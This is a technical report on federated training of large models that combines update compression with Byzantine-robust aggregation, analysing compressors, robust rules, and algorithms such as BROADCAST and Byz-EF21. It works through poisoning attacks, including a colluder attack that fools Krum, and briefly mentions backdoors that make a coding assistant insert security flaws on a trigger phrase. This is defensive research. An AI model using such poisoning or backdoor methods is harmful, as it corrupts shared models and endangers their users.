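# Compressed client updates and robustness to malicious participants in federated training of large models

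## Background: compressing updates and aggregating them robustly

Federated training is a way to train one machine-learning model on many computers while each keeps its own data. A central server holds the model. Each participating computer, or client, works out how the model should change to fit its data and sends the server a vector of proposed changes, called its update. The server combines the updates and the cycle repeats. *Federated Learning* (Konečný, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) considers a setting where the typical client is a mobile phone on a slow connection. Updates in this setting are large and slow to send, so clients compress them. The server also cannot check how a client arrived at its update, so a broken or hostile client can send anything.

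Researchers have mostly studied these problems separately. In *Communication Compression for Byzantine Robust Learning*, Rammal, Gruntkowska and colleagues (2024) counted only five earlier papers that addressed both. But the problems interact when the server combines the updates, because it has to limit the influence of bad updates by comparing vectors that compression has already altered.

### One round

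A model is a list of d adjustable numbers, its parameters. The loss measures how badly the model does on some data, and the gradient is the vector of the loss's slopes, one per parameter. Training takes many small steps against the gradient to reduce the loss. In a federated round, as Konečný and colleagues describe it, the server picks some clients and sends them the current model. Each client trains on its own data and uploads its update. The server then aggregates the updates, normally by averaging, and applies the result to the model. The update can be a single gradient. More often, the client takes several local steps and sends the difference between its final model and the one it received, which many papers call a pseudo-gradient.

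This report uses "federated" broadly. Clients may be phones, or companies and hospitals that hold their own records. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) includes companies and hospitals among its intended participants. The same four steps also apply when strangers on the internet lend their processors to train a language model together. In that case the data may well be public, and the aim is speed rather than privacy.

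Upload bandwidth is a major constraint on federated training of large models. A model with 7 billion parameters, at 32 bits (4 bytes) each, produces an update of 28 gigabytes, or 224 billion bits. In 2016, Konečný and colleagues cited average US speeds of 18.9 megabits per second for upload and 55 for download. At that upload speed, one client would need about three hours and twenty minutes to send one update. Even at one gigabit per second, each round's upload would take almost four minutes.

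### Compressors

A compressor turns an update into a shorter message, from which the server rebuilds an approximation of the update. The toy update g = (5, −3, 1, 1) can show how common compressors work. Its squared length ‖g‖² is 25 + 9 + 1 + 1 = 36, so its length is 6.

Quantisation represents each number with fewer bits. Stochastic quantisation rounds each number at random to one of a few allowed levels, with probabilities chosen so that the rounding errors average to zero. *QSGD* (Alistarh, Grubic and colleagues, 2016) places s evenly spaced levels between zero and the length of the vector. With s = 2, the allowed sizes for the toy update are 0, 3 and 6. The 5 becomes 6 with probability 2/3 and 3 with probability 1/3, which averages to 5. The −3 is unchanged, and each 1 becomes 3 with probability 1/3 and otherwise 0. The one-bit scheme of Konečný and colleagues is cruder because it allows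 only the largest and smallest values in the vector, so each 1 becomes 5 or −3 with equal probability.

The sign compressor keeps only the sign of each coordinate, which discards the update's scale. *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes* (Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues, 2019) therefore multiplies the signs by the average absolute value of the coordinates. For four coordinates whose absolute values sum to 10, this average is 10/4 = 2.5.

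In sparsification, a client sends only k of the d coordinates of its update. The ratio α = d/k is the compression ratio, and the set of coordinates sent is the client's mask. Rand-k picks the mask at random, and the server multiplies the values it receives by α to compensate for the missing coordinates. The client and server can both derive a random mask from a shared seed, so communicating the positions takes almost no bandwidth. Top-k picks the k coordinates with the largest absolute values, whose positions depend on the data, so the client has to send the positions too.

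A random projection multiplies the update by a random matrix with k rows, giving k numbers that each mix all d coordinates. Suppose k = 2 and the random signs in the two rows are (+, +, +, +) and (+, −, +, −). The signed sums of the toy update are 4 and 8, and after division by √2 their squared length is (16 + 64)/2 = 40, fairly close to the true 36. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that such projections nearly preserve the lengths of vectors and the distances between them when k is large enough. *Beyond Trade-offs* (2025) uses random projection for this reason, because it looks for compressors that leave the guarantees of robust aggregation intact.

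Last, a client can arrange the update as a matrix and send a low-rank approximation of it, in the form of two thin matrices whose product is close to the original. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank of 8 means sending 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, a 256-fold reduction. Konečný and colleagues generated one of the two thin matrices from a random seed, so clients trained and sent only the other.

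| Compressor | One possible rebuilt version of (5, −3, 1, 1) | Squared error | Unbiased? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic quantisation, s = 2 | (6, −3, 0, 3) | 6 | yes |
| Scaled sign | (2.5, −2.5, 2.5, 2.5) | 11 | no |
| Rand-2, first and third coordinates | (10, 0, 2, 0) | 36 | yes |
| Top-2 | (5, −3, 0, 0) | 2 | no |
| Random projection to two numbers | (6, −2, 6, −2) | 36 | yes |
| Best rank-one form, as a 2 × 2 matrix | (5.04, −2.93, 0.31, −0.18) | 1.9 | no |

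The messages in the table differ in length, so comparing their errors is not a fair way to rank the compressors. The rank-one form saves nothing on a matrix this small. Compressors can also be combined. On a small image classifier, Konečný and colleagues applied a random rotation to even out the sizes of the coordinates, kept 6.25% of them and sent each with 2 bits. This cut the upload for the compressed layers by a factor of 256 and slowed training only a little.

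### Bias, noise and error feedback

The last column of the table marks the distinction that matters most for the theory. An unbiased compressor gives back the original update on average over its own random choices. Any single rebuilt version may be far off, and the random difference between it and the original is the compression noise. For Rand-k, Gupta, Honsell and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning*, give the bound

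E‖C(g) − g‖² ≤ (α − 1)‖g‖²,

where C(g) is the rebuilt update and E is the average over random masks. In the toy case α = 2 and the bound is 36, which is exactly the error in the table. If the client sends one coordinate instead of two, α is 4 and the average squared error rises to 108. At a compression ratio of 100 the noise has 99 times the squared length of the signal. An ordinary average copes with this, because the independent noise of many clients largely cancels.

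A biased compressor makes systematic errors. Top-k does not scale up the coordinates it keeps, and its squared error is at most (1 − 1/α)‖g‖², usually far less. *On Biased Compression for Distributed Learning* (Beznosikov, Horváth and colleagues, 2020) calculates that, of 10,000 coordinates drawn from a standard normal distribution, three chosen at random retain 3 units of squared length on average, while the three largest retain about 44. However, the small coordinates may never be sent, and different clients' omissions may not cancel.

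They can even reverse the direction of training. In an example from the same paper, three clients hold gradients proportional to (−11, 9, 9), (9, −11, 9) and (9, 9, −11). The true average is positive in every coordinate. Under Top-1, each client sends only its −11, so the server's average is negative in every coordinate. The model therefore moves the wrong way, and its parameters grow exponentially. Plain signs fail similarly. Karimireddy and colleagues give the example of a gradient that equals 4 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise. Its mean is +1/4, but the mean of its sign is −1/2.

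The usual cure is error feedback, which goes back to work on one-bit gradients in 2014. The client keeps a residual e, which starts at zero, and each round goes as follows:

1. Add the residual to the new scaled gradient: p = γg + e, where γ is the step size.
2. Compress p and send C(p).
3. Store what compression dropped: the new e is p − C(p).

Suppose a client uses Top-1, γ is 1 and the gradient stays at (5, −3, 1, 1). In the first round, the client sends the 5 and keeps (0, −3, 1, 1). In the second, p is (5, −6, 2, 2), so the client sends the −6. Smaller coordinates take longer to be sent, but they keep accumulating until they are large enough. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that the residual stays bounded and that training with error feedback eventually converges at the same rate as without compression. However, error feedback makes it harder for the server to judge clients, because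 an honest message now mixes this round's gradient with leftovers from earlier rounds.

### Byzantine clients

In distributed computing, a participant that may send anything is called Byzantine, whether the cause is malice, faulty memory or buggy software. In Gupta and colleagues' version of the standard threat model, an adversary controls at most f of the n clients, and the server does not know which ones. The Byzantine clients can collude, know the server's algorithm, and see every message between the server and the honest clients. The server itself is honest. A real attacker is unlikely to see that much, but a defence that works against this adversary also works against weaker ones.

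Most of the literature studies attacks that aim to ruin the model, or at least to keep it from improving. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, test against five that recur throughout the field:

- Sign flipping: the client sends the negative of an honest update.
- Fall of Empires: the colluders send a negative multiple of the honest average.
- A Little Is Enough: the colluders shift the honest average by a modest multiple of the honest standard deviation, so that no single message stands out.
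- Label flipping: the client follows the protocol but trains on wrong labels.
- Mimic: all the colluders copy one honest client, whose data then count far too much.

An attacker who plants a backdoor wants the model to work normally except on chosen inputs. For instance, a coding assistant might insert a security flaw whenever the prompt contains a certain phrase. Nearly all the theory of robust aggregation is about the loss on honest clients' data, which a well-made backdoor hardly changes. A proof that training converges despite Byzantine clients therefore does not rule out a backdoor.

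### Robust aggregation rules

If the server simply averages client updates, a single malicious client can move the result to any value. Suppose four honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, whose mean is 1.05, and a fifth client sends −100. The average of all five is −19.16. The median is 1.0, and it would still be 1.0 if the fifth client had sent minus a billion. The fifth client could move the median to 1.1 by sending a large positive number, but it cannot move the median outside the range of the honest values.

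A robust aggregation rule extends this idea to vectors with millions or billions of coordinates. For each coordinate, the trimmed mean sorts the n values, discards the f largest and the f smallest, and averages the rest. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each coordinate. The geometric median is the point with the smallest summed distance to all n updates, so it depends on whole vectors.

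Krum selects one of the clients' updates. For each update, the server adds up the squared distances to its n − f nearest neighbours, counting the update itself as one of them, and selects the update with the smallest total. (*Fixing by Mixing* uses this version; the original uses one neighbour fewer.) A bad update far from all the others has a large total, so the server doesn't select it. The server can select a bad update that is close to the honest ones, but such an update does limited harm.

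In nearest-neighbour mixing, the server first replaces each update with the average of its n − f nearest neighbours, counting the update itself, and then applies one of the other rules to the mixed vectors. Mixing brings the honest updates closer together, which makes it harder for an attacker to pass off a malicious update as honest.

All of these rules depend on the distances between updates or the order of values within a coordinate, which the server can compute only from the messages it receives.

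### How robust is a rule?

Allouah and colleagues proposed a measure in *Fixing by Mixing* that much later work has adopted. Call the mean squared distance of the honest updates from their own average the spread. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any n vectors and any choice of n − f of them as the honest set S,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²,

where x̄ is the average over S and the sum runs over S. In words, the squared error of the rule is at most κ times the spread. The condition has to hold for every possible S because the server does not know which clients are honest. The plain average satisfies it for no finite κ once f is at least 1. In the five-number example the spread is 0.0125 and the median misses the honest mean by 0.05, a squared error of 0.0025, or 0.2 times the spread.

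κ can never be smaller than f/(n − 2f), and the same five clients illustrate the proof. Suppose four of them send 0 and one sends 1. If the 1 is the bad value, the honest updates have zero spread, so the rule must output exactly 0. If one of the zeros is bad instead, the honest values are 0, 0, 0 and 1, with mean 1/4 and spread 3/16. The server can't distinguish the two cases, so it must output 0 in the second case too, which gives a squared error of 1/16. The ratio of squared error to spread is then 1/3, which is f/(n − 2f) for n = 5 and f = 1.

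The next table lists the proven coefficients alongside the accuracy Allouah and colleagues measured in that paper when they trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits. Four of the 17 clients were Byzantine, and the honest clients held very different mixes of digits. The table shows the lowest accuracy across the five attacks. For comparison, averaging reached 98% without attackers, and random guessing gives about 10%.

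| Rule | Proven κ | κ for n = 17, f = 4 | Lowest accuracy, rule alone | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 6f/(n − 2f) · (1 + f/(n − 2f)) | 3.9 | 27% | 79% |
| Geometric median | 4(1 + f/(n − 2f))² | 8.3 | 58% | 75% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 4(1 + f/(n − 2f))² | 8.3 | 19% | 75% |
| Krum | 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)) | 8.7 | 10% | 70% |

The lower limit on κ in this setting is 0.44. For a fixed share of attackers below one half, the trimmed mean comes within a constant factor of the limit. The other three rules do not come that close when attackers are few, because their κ never falls below a constant. Mixing fixes this by turning a rule with coefficient κ into one with coefficient at most 8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1). With 2 attackers among 100 clients, mixing lowers the bound for the geometric median from 4.2 to 0.84.

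These constants are worst-case bounds, not forecasts. For 4 attackers among 17 clients, the mixing formula raises the geometric median's bound from 8.3 to 23, yet in the experiment mixing improved the worst result of every rule by a wide margin. The trimmed mean has the best κ of the four rules, but without mixing it did much worse than the geometric median. κ does reliably capture the dependence on the spread.

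### Heterogeneity

Honest updates differ even when nobody compresses anything, because clients hold different data. This heterogeneity is what a Byzantine client hides behind. If honest clients could differ without limit, as Rammal and colleagues point out, an attacker could send any vector at all and pass for a client with unusual data. So every guarantee assumes some bound, and the usual one has two constants, G and B. At every setting of the parameters, the spread of the honest gradients must satisfy

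spread ≤ G² + B²‖∇L‖²,

where ∇L is the average honest gradient. G² covers disagreement that remains even where the average gradient is zero. The B² term lets disagreement grow when the model is far from a solution.

Earlier theory bounded the spread of client gradients using G alone. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) shows with an example why that is too strict. Two clients fit a line by least squares, and at parameter value θ their gradients are θ and 0. The spread is θ²/4, which no constant G² can bound for all θ. But the average gradient is θ/2, so the condition that uses both G and B holds with G = 0 and B = 1.

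The second constant, B, lowers the share of Byzantine participants that training can tolerate. The same paper proves that no algorithm can give a meaningful guarantee once that share, f/n, reaches 1/(2 + B²). This threshold is the familiar one half when B = 0 and falls to one third when B = 1. Below the threshold, an error proportional to G² · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) is unavoidable, however long training runs.

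Gaucher and colleagues show that if the rule is (f, κ)-robust and the heterogeneity condition holds, the squared error between the server's aggregate and the true honest gradient is at most κG² + κB²‖∇L‖². The first term limits the final accuracy. The second is harmless as long as κB² is below 1, because the error then shrinks along with the gradient.

That line assumes the server receives honest clients' gradients exactly, but compression gives it only approximations. Noise from quantisation or Rand-k adds to the spread that κ multiplies. With a mask, most coordinates of a bad update never reach the server, and with signs, the server has no magnitudes to compare. However, limiting clients to one bit per coordinate also prevents a malicious client from sending an extreme value such as −100. It is unclear whether compression still lets the server recognise a bad update, or at least limit its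 effect.

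## How compression noise hides malicious updates

A robust aggregation rule can err by up to κ times the spread of the honest updates. Independent compression noise increases that spread, so a malicious update can lie further from the true gradient without standing out. *BROADCAST* (Zhu and Ling, 2021) was among the first papers to analyse this effect.

### From noise to spread

Suppose h honest clients all hold the same gradient g, so only compression can make their updates differ. Without compression, they send identical vectors, so the spread is zero and any rule with a finite κ returns exactly g, whatever the attackers send.

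Now let each client apply Rand-k with its own mask. The rebuilt update is g plus noise that averages to zero and has an expected squared length of (α − 1)‖g‖². The noise is independent across clients, so their average retains 1/h of it. The expected spread around that average is

(1 − 1/h)(α − 1)‖g‖²,

and κ times this quantity limits the expected squared error of the rule, measured from the honest average.

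Suppose 20 clients each send a tenth of their coordinates, so α is 10 and the noise in each update is 9‖g‖². If all 20 are honest and the server averages their updates, the squared error is 9/20, or 0.45‖g‖². If four are Byzantine, the spread of the other 16 is 15/16 · 9, or about 8.4‖g‖². The smallest possible κ is f/(n − 2f) = 1/3, so even the best possible rule guarantees only that the error is at most about 2.8‖g‖². A server that ignored every client and output zero would have an error of only ‖g‖². A bound above ‖g‖² allows the aggregate to point away from g, which would increase the loss.

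Colluders can use that room to attack Krum. An honest message in this example is 10 times the gradient on the client's mask and zero elsewhere. Two masks share about a hundredth of all coordinates, and the squared distance between two honest messages averages 18‖g‖². If the four colluders draw their masks properly but send −8 times the gradient on them, their squared distance from an honest message also averages 18‖g‖², so they are no further from the honest clients than the honest clients are from each other. The colluders are closer to each other, with an average squared distance of about 11.5‖g‖².

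Krum adds up each message's squared distances to its 15 nearest neighbours. The total is about 15 × 18 = 270 for an honest message and 12 × 18 + 3 × 11.5 ≈ 251 for a malicious one. If the gradient is spread over many coordinates, the totals stay close to these values, so Krum selects a malicious message because its total is lower. The model then moves the wrong way on every coordinate in that message.

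### Why more clients don't fix it

With 200 honest clients instead of 20, the error of the plain average falls tenfold to 0.045‖g‖², because independent noise cancels. But if a fifth of the 200 are Byzantine, κ is still at least 1/3 and the guaranteed error bound is still about 3‖g‖². The attackers' advantage comes from the spread of the honest messages, which does not shrink as more clients are added.

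Adding honest clients lowers the bound if the number of attackers stays fixed. With 4 attackers among 200 clients, the best κ is 1/48 and the bound falls to 0.19‖g‖². This offers little protection in a system anyone can join, because an attacker can add clients too.

### What an algorithm can remove

In real training, honest updates also differ for two other reasons. Each client usually estimates its gradient from a small random sample of its data, a minibatch, which adds minibatch noise. Clients also hold different data, which is the heterogeneity described earlier. Zhu and Ling bounded the expected squared error of the geometric median, under Rand-k, by

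2c² · [minibatch noise + heterogeneity + (α − 1) · mean squared length of the honest updates],

plus a small term for computing the median inexactly. Here c = (2 − 2a)/(1 − 2a), where a is the Byzantine share of clients. The compression term depends on the full length of the updates, while the other two depend only on how much they vary. Compression noise can therefore be large even when the clients agree perfectly.

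The same calculation works with the heterogeneity constants G and B. If clients send full gradients through independent Rand-k masks, the expected spread is at most

αG² + (α − 1 + αB²)‖∇L‖².

Compression has the same effect on the bound as more heterogeneous data, replacing G² with αG² and B² with α − 1 + αB². The error is harmless far from a solution only if κ(α − 1 + αB²) is below 1. Even with B = 0 and the best possible κ, the Byzantine share must be below 1/(α + 1). This limit is one half without compression, 1 in 11 when clients send a tenth of their coordinates, and 1 in 101 when they send a hundredth.

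An algorithm can reduce minibatch noise with larger batches or by combining gradients from several rounds. It can reduce compression noise by changing what clients compress or by giving all clients the same mask. It cannot remove heterogeneity, which comes from the clients' data.

### Quantisation with few levels

Stochastic quantisation is also unbiased, and clients round independently, so the same argument applies with a different noise level. For the toy update (5, −3, 1, 1), the average squared error is 6 with two quantisation levels above zero and 24 with one.

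The noise grows with the number of coordinates. If all d coordinates of an update g have the same size and the client uses s levels, with s below √d, the expected noise is (√d/s − 1)‖g‖². Each coordinate is much smaller than the lowest non-zero level, so it is usually rounded to zero and occasionally rounded up to that level, which is far too large. With a million coordinates and one level, the noise is 999‖g‖². A client can reduce the noise by splitting the update into blocks and scaling the levels to each block's norm.

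The table applies the 20-client example to several compressors. The quantisation rows assume blocks of 512 coordinates of equal size. All values are multiples of ‖g‖².

| Compressor | Noise per update | Error of the average, 20 honest clients | Best possible guarantee, 4 of 20 Byzantine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rand-k, half the coordinates | 1 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Rand-k, a quarter | 3 | 0.15 | 0.94 |
| Rand-k, a tenth | 9 | 0.45 | 2.8 |
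| Rand-k, a hundredth | 99 | 5.0 | 31 |
| Quantisation, 8 bits (s = 127) | 0.008 | 0.0004 | 0.002 |
| Quantisation, 4 bits (s = 7) | 2.2 | 0.11 | 0.70 |
| Quantisation, one level (s = 1) | 22 | 1.1 | 6.8 |

At 8 bits per coordinate, quantization adds almost no noise that could hide a malicious update. With one quantization level, each coordinate takes one of three values and needs about 1.6 bits, a twentyfold saving over 32 bits. Rand-k has noise of 19‖g‖² at the same saving, so the two methods are about equally exposed to malicious updates there. Scaling the levels to the largest coordinate in a block, instead of the block's Euclidean norm, reduces quantization noise.

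### BROADCAST, an early remedy

In 2021, Zhu and Ling compared training with and without attackers, for losses with a single well-defined minimum. Without attackers, the server averages the compressed gradients. Compression slows training by forcing smaller steps, but their bound on the final error does not depend on α. With attackers, the server takes the geometric median, and the bound gains a term proportional to c²(α − 1)M², where M² is an upper bound on the mean squared length of a minibatch gradient. At α = 10, this term is at least nine times the term for minibatch noise.

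Their algorithm, BROADCAST, reduces both kinds of noise. To reduce compression noise, clients compress differences. The server and each client keep identical copies of a reference vector v, and each round they do the following:

1. The client compresses the difference between its new gradient and v, and sends C(g − v).
2. The server rebuilds the gradient as v + C(g − v).
3. Both sides replace v with v + βC(g − v), where β is a small constant.

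The noise is now proportional to ‖g − v‖² instead of ‖g‖². With Rand-k and β = 1/α, the third step copies the current values of the sent coordinates into v, so v holds the last reported value of each coordinate. If g stays fixed, v starts at zero and α is 10, the expected noise starts at 9‖g‖² and falls by 10% each round, so it is below 0.9‖g‖² after 22 rounds.

But minibatch gradients vary from step to step, which would keep the differences from shrinking, so BROADCAST adds an existing variance-reduction method, SAGA. Each client stores the latest gradient it computed for each of its training examples. When it draws an example again, it subtracts the stored gradient from the new one and adds the average of all stored gradients. As the model settles, the new and stored gradients converge and the minibatch noise fades. SAGA needs too much memory for large models. For a model with 7 billion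 parameters, storing gradients for 10,000 examples at 32 bits per number would take 280 terabytes.

The main experiments trained logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on two public datasets. COVTYPE has 581,012 examples with 54 features, and Mushrooms has 8,124 examples with 112 features. There were 50 honest clients, which received random, equal shares of the data, and 20 Byzantine ones. Honest clients used Rand-k with a tenth of the coordinates, which for COVTYPE means about five numbers per message. The attackers used Top-k to keep their messages strong, and Zhu and Ling tested three attacks:

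- Gaussian: random vectors centred on the honest average, with variance 30.
- Sign flipping: −3 times the honest average.
- Zero gradient: vectors chosen so that all the messages sum to zero before compression.

The geometric median did worse with compressed gradients than with uncompressed ones under the Gaussian attack, and compression left large errors under the other two attacks. Adding SAGA alone did not solve this. BROADCAST, which combines SAGA with compressed differences, withstood all three attacks about as well as uncompressed SAGA with the geometric median. It also beat a version that compressed differences without SAGA, so both parts contributed.

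A further test used MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, to train a network with two layers of 50 neurons across 180 honest clients and 20 Byzantine ones. BROADCAST reached high accuracy under every attack. A rival method that discards the longest 15% of messages had about 8% lower accuracy under sign flipping, because it did not remove all the malicious messages.

At useful compression ratios, Zhu and Ling's theorem does not support their conclusion that BROADCAST achieves "gradient compression for free". The theorem requires (α − 1)c² to be at most μ²/(56L²), where μ and L are the smallest and largest curvature of the loss. Since c is at least 2 and μ is at most L, clients would have to send more than 99.5% of their coordinates, but in the experiments they sent 10%. The bound on the final error also multiplies heterogeneity by 1 + 6(α − 1), which is 55 at α = 10. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust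 Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (Li, Liu and Yi, 2026) lists BROADCAST's final error as proportional to καG², and that of several later noise-reducing algorithms as proportional to κG².

### How much do robust rules lose in practice?

The guarantee based on κ covers the worst possible arrangement of honest updates, and random compression noise usually produces a less harmful one. In the 20-client example, suppose the four colluders ignore the masks and send enormous multiples of −g. The geometric median limits the pull of each message, however large it is. If the gradient is spread over many coordinates, the median ends up near g/4 plus the noise of the honest average. Its squared distance from that average is about 0.56‖g‖², while the median's proven κ of 7.1 allows 60‖g‖². The model still moves in roughly the right direction, whereas the much milder attack described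 earlier defeats Krum.

The geometric median fails at higher compression. The colluders shift it by √((α − 1)/16) times the length of g, which is more than the length of g once α exceeds 17. When clients send a hundredth of their coordinates (α = 100), the median is near −1.5g plus noise, so the attack reverses training.

Recent experiments are less clear, partly because many test algorithms that already reduce noise. Gupta and colleagues varied the compression ratio for an algorithm that combines a shared mask with momentum, a running average of each client's past updates. Ten honest clients trained a small network on MNIST under the Fall of Empires attack, and the server used the trimmed mean. With one attacker, reaching 85% accuracy took 10.6 rounds when clients sent everything and 81 when they sent 5% of the coordinates. With three attackers, it took 18.2 and 133.8 rounds. The two extra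 attackers multiplied the number of rounds by about 1.7 in both cases, so compression did not make them proportionally more harmful. Some of the slowdown under compression came from a smaller step size, which the experimenters had tuned without attackers.

Their results on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, fit the theory better. They used the same step size throughout and counted the rounds needed to reach 40% accuracy. With one attacker, cutting the share of coordinates from 75% to 25% lowered the number of rounds only slightly, from 28.4 to 25.2. With three attackers, the same cut raised it from 67.6 to 86.8. The earlier algorithm by Rammal and colleagues showed the opposite trend in the same test, taking 246 rounds at 75% and 152 at 25%.

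Li and colleagues tested a version of BROADCAST without SAGA on CIFAR-10, with 8 Byzantine clients out of 20 and a tenth of the coordinates sent. With the geometric median and nearest-neighbour mixing, accuracy was 67.6% without attackers and 51.6% under the worst of four attacks. Their own best algorithm scored 82.3% and 66.2%, so both methods lost about 16 points to the attack. They used a single compression ratio, so these results do not show how much of that loss the attackers would have caused without compression.

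The kind of compression noise may matter as well as the amount. *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov, 2026) studies a defence that scores each message by how well it aligns with a gradient the server computes on trusted data. Random projections have noise of a similar size to Rand-k, but they nearly preserve a gradient's length with high probability, and Rand-k does not. A Rand-k message can miss the important part of a gradient. For example, if a gradient has only one non-zero coordinate and clients send a tenth of their coordinates, about nine in ten messages contain only zeros, so the server cannot score them.

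## Algorithms that reduce compression noise before aggregation

BROADCAST reduces compression noise before aggregation, but it needs too much memory for large models. Later algorithms avoid this problem. In most of them, the server builds up an estimate of each client's gradient over many rounds and applies the robust rule to these estimates instead of to the latest messages.

### Filtering messages by length

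In 2021, Ghosh, Maity and colleagues proposed an early method that leaves the compression noise in place. Each client compresses its gradients with error feedback and stores the residual. The server discards the messages with the largest norms and averages the rest, and it stores nothing about individual clients. The method works with biased compressors such as Top-k. Its guarantee assumes that clients compute gradients over all their data. As Gupta and colleagues note, it also assumes that gradients are sub-exponential, which means that extreme values are very rare.

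If the server discards the longest messages, one for each attacker, a malicious message can survive only when a longer honest message is discarded in its place. This limits the damage, but the filter does not check a message's direction. Suppose 16 honest clients send g and four colluding clients send −g, made very slightly shorter. The server discards four honest messages, and the average of the remaining 12 honest and four malicious ones is about g/2, so training runs at roughly half speed. Error feedback makes the filter less precise, because honest messages also vary in length as residuals build up and clear.

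### Sending changes instead of gradients

Gorbunov, Horváth and colleagues proposed Byz-VR-MARINA in 2023. Like BROADCAST, it reduces noise by compressing differences, in this case the change in a client's gradient from one model to the next. Rammal and colleagues describe its rounds as follows:

1. The server broadcasts its latest aggregate, and each client uses it to compute the new model.
2. With a small probability p, all clients send their full gradients uncompressed.
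3. Otherwise, each client computes a minibatch gradient at the new model and at the previous one, and sends the compressed difference. The server adds this difference to its latest aggregate to rebuild the client's gradient.
4. The server applies a robust rule to the rebuilt gradients.

The occasional full gradients clear accumulated errors but increase communication. If α is 10 and p is 1/10, a client sends an average of 0.1d + 0.9 × 0.1d = 0.19d values per round, nearly twice as many as with compressed messages alone.

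Another weakness of the third step is that the server uses the latest aggregate, which contains any error the attackers have introduced, as the starting point for every honest client's gradient. With B = 0, the proven final error is proportional to κG²/p. Since p is at most 1/α, κG²/p is at least ten times κG² when α is 10.

Rammal and colleagues fixed this in Byz-VR-MARINA 2.0 by changing one line, so that the server adds each difference to its previous estimate of that client's own gradient. The final error falls to order κG², and when B is above zero, the proven tolerance for attackers rises by a factor of about 1/p. But the server has to store a separate estimate for every client, whereas the original needed only the latest aggregate.

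Their main algorithm, Byz-DASHA-PAGE, also removes the uncompressed rounds. Each client tracks its own gradient in a vector h and keeps a copy of the server's estimate of it, v. A round has three steps:

1. The client updates h. Usually it adds the change in a minibatch gradient between the old and new models, and occasionally it recomputes the full gradient.
2. It compresses and sends the change in h plus a · (old h − v), where a = 1/(2α − 1).
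3. The client and server both add the message to v, and the server aggregates the estimates robustly.

The second part of the message gradually corrects the error left by earlier compression. If the gradient stays fixed, the expected squared gap between v and the gradient is multiplied by 1 − 2a + αa² each round. With α = 10, a is 1/19 and this quantity falls by 7.8% per round, halving about every nine rounds. The theorem assumes that the server starts with each client's exact gradient, which requires each client to send one full-size message at the beginning.

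Byz-DASHA-PAGE also needs fewer rounds in theory than Byz-VR-MARINA 2.0. The bounds contain a factor that depends on compression and minibatch size. If each client holds 10,000 examples, uses minibatches of 100 and sends a tenth of its coordinates, this factor is about 32 for Byz-VR-MARINA 2.0 and 10 for Byz-DASHA-PAGE.

Both algorithms need a bound on how differently the clients' gradients change as the model moves. Rammal and colleagues note that such a bound always exists if each client's loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at a limited rate. Gupta and colleagues give an example with no such bound, in which two clients have the losses Lx²/2 + x⁴/12 and Lx²/2 − x⁴/12. The average of these losses is a parabola, but the difference between their gradients grows ever faster as x grows.

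Rammal and colleagues tested the algorithms by training a logistic regression model to recognise phishing websites, with 3 Byzantine clients out of 16. Both new algorithms converged faster than the original Byz-VR-MARINA under four attacks. When the honest clients had the same data distribution, Byz-DASHA-PAGE was the fastest.

### Biased compressors and Byz-EF21

Those algorithms require unbiased compressors, which excludes Top-k. Rammal and colleagues also proposed Byz-EF21, which allows biased ones. Each client and the server keep the same estimate v of that client's gradient. Each round, the client computes its full gradient, compresses the difference between the gradient and v, and sends the result. Both sides add this message to v, and the server then aggregates the clients' estimates.

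In the earlier Top-1 example, where the gradient stays at (5, −3, 1, 1), ordinary error feedback sends 5, then −6, then 10. Byz-EF21, starting from v = 0, sends 5, −3, 1 and 1, so v equals the gradient exactly after four rounds. The server's robust aggregator can then compare accurate estimates of honest clients' gradients instead of messages that mix gradients from several rounds.

The guarantee is weaker than for Byz-DASHA-PAGE when attackers are few. With B = 0, the final error is proportional to (κ + √κ)G² instead of κG². With 2 attackers among 100 clients and the best possible κ, the error is about eight times larger, ignoring constants. A variant, Byz-EF21-BC, applies the same method to the model the server sends out, so it compresses traffic in both directions.

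### How momentum reduces noise

Momentum gives another way to combine information from several rounds. For each client, it keeps a running average

mₜ = βmₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)xₜ,

where xₜ is the new gradient or message and β is between 0 and 1. Suppose xₜ is a fixed gradient g plus noise ξₜ that is independent from round to round. After many rounds,

mₜ = g + (1 − β)(ξₜ + βξₜ₋₁ + β²ξₜ₋₂ + …).

The variances of independent terms add, so the noise variance is multiplied by

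(1 − β)²(1 + β² + β⁴ + …) = (1 − β)/(1 + β).

Momentum cuts the noise variance by a factor of (1 + β)/(1 − β), which is 19 for β = 0.9 and 199 for β = 0.99.

In the earlier example of 20 clients that each send a tenth of their coordinates, the noise in one update falls from 9‖g‖² to 0.47‖g‖². With four attackers, the best possible guarantee improves from 2.8‖g‖² to 0.15‖g‖². Attacks don't weaken in the same way, because attackers can push in the same direction every round. But the honest updates are now closer together, so an attacker has to push more gently to avoid standing out.

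With β = 0.9, the average mostly reflects the last ten or twenty rounds, so it lags when the gradient changes. A larger β removes more noise but requires smaller steps to keep the old gradients relevant.

There is also a more general reason to use history. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 proof that an algorithm cannot guarantee convergence with Byzantine clients if its output stays the same when gradients are shuffled among clients. Per-client momentum is not subject to this result because the server or client tracks what each participant has contributed over time.

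### Compressed momentum filtering

*Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Learning via Compressed Momentum Filtering* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) adds momentum to Byz-EF21. Each client stores a momentum vector m and a copy of v, the server's estimate of m. The client updates m with a minibatch gradient, then sends a compressed version of m − v. The client and server both add this message to v, and the server aggregates the estimates for all clients.

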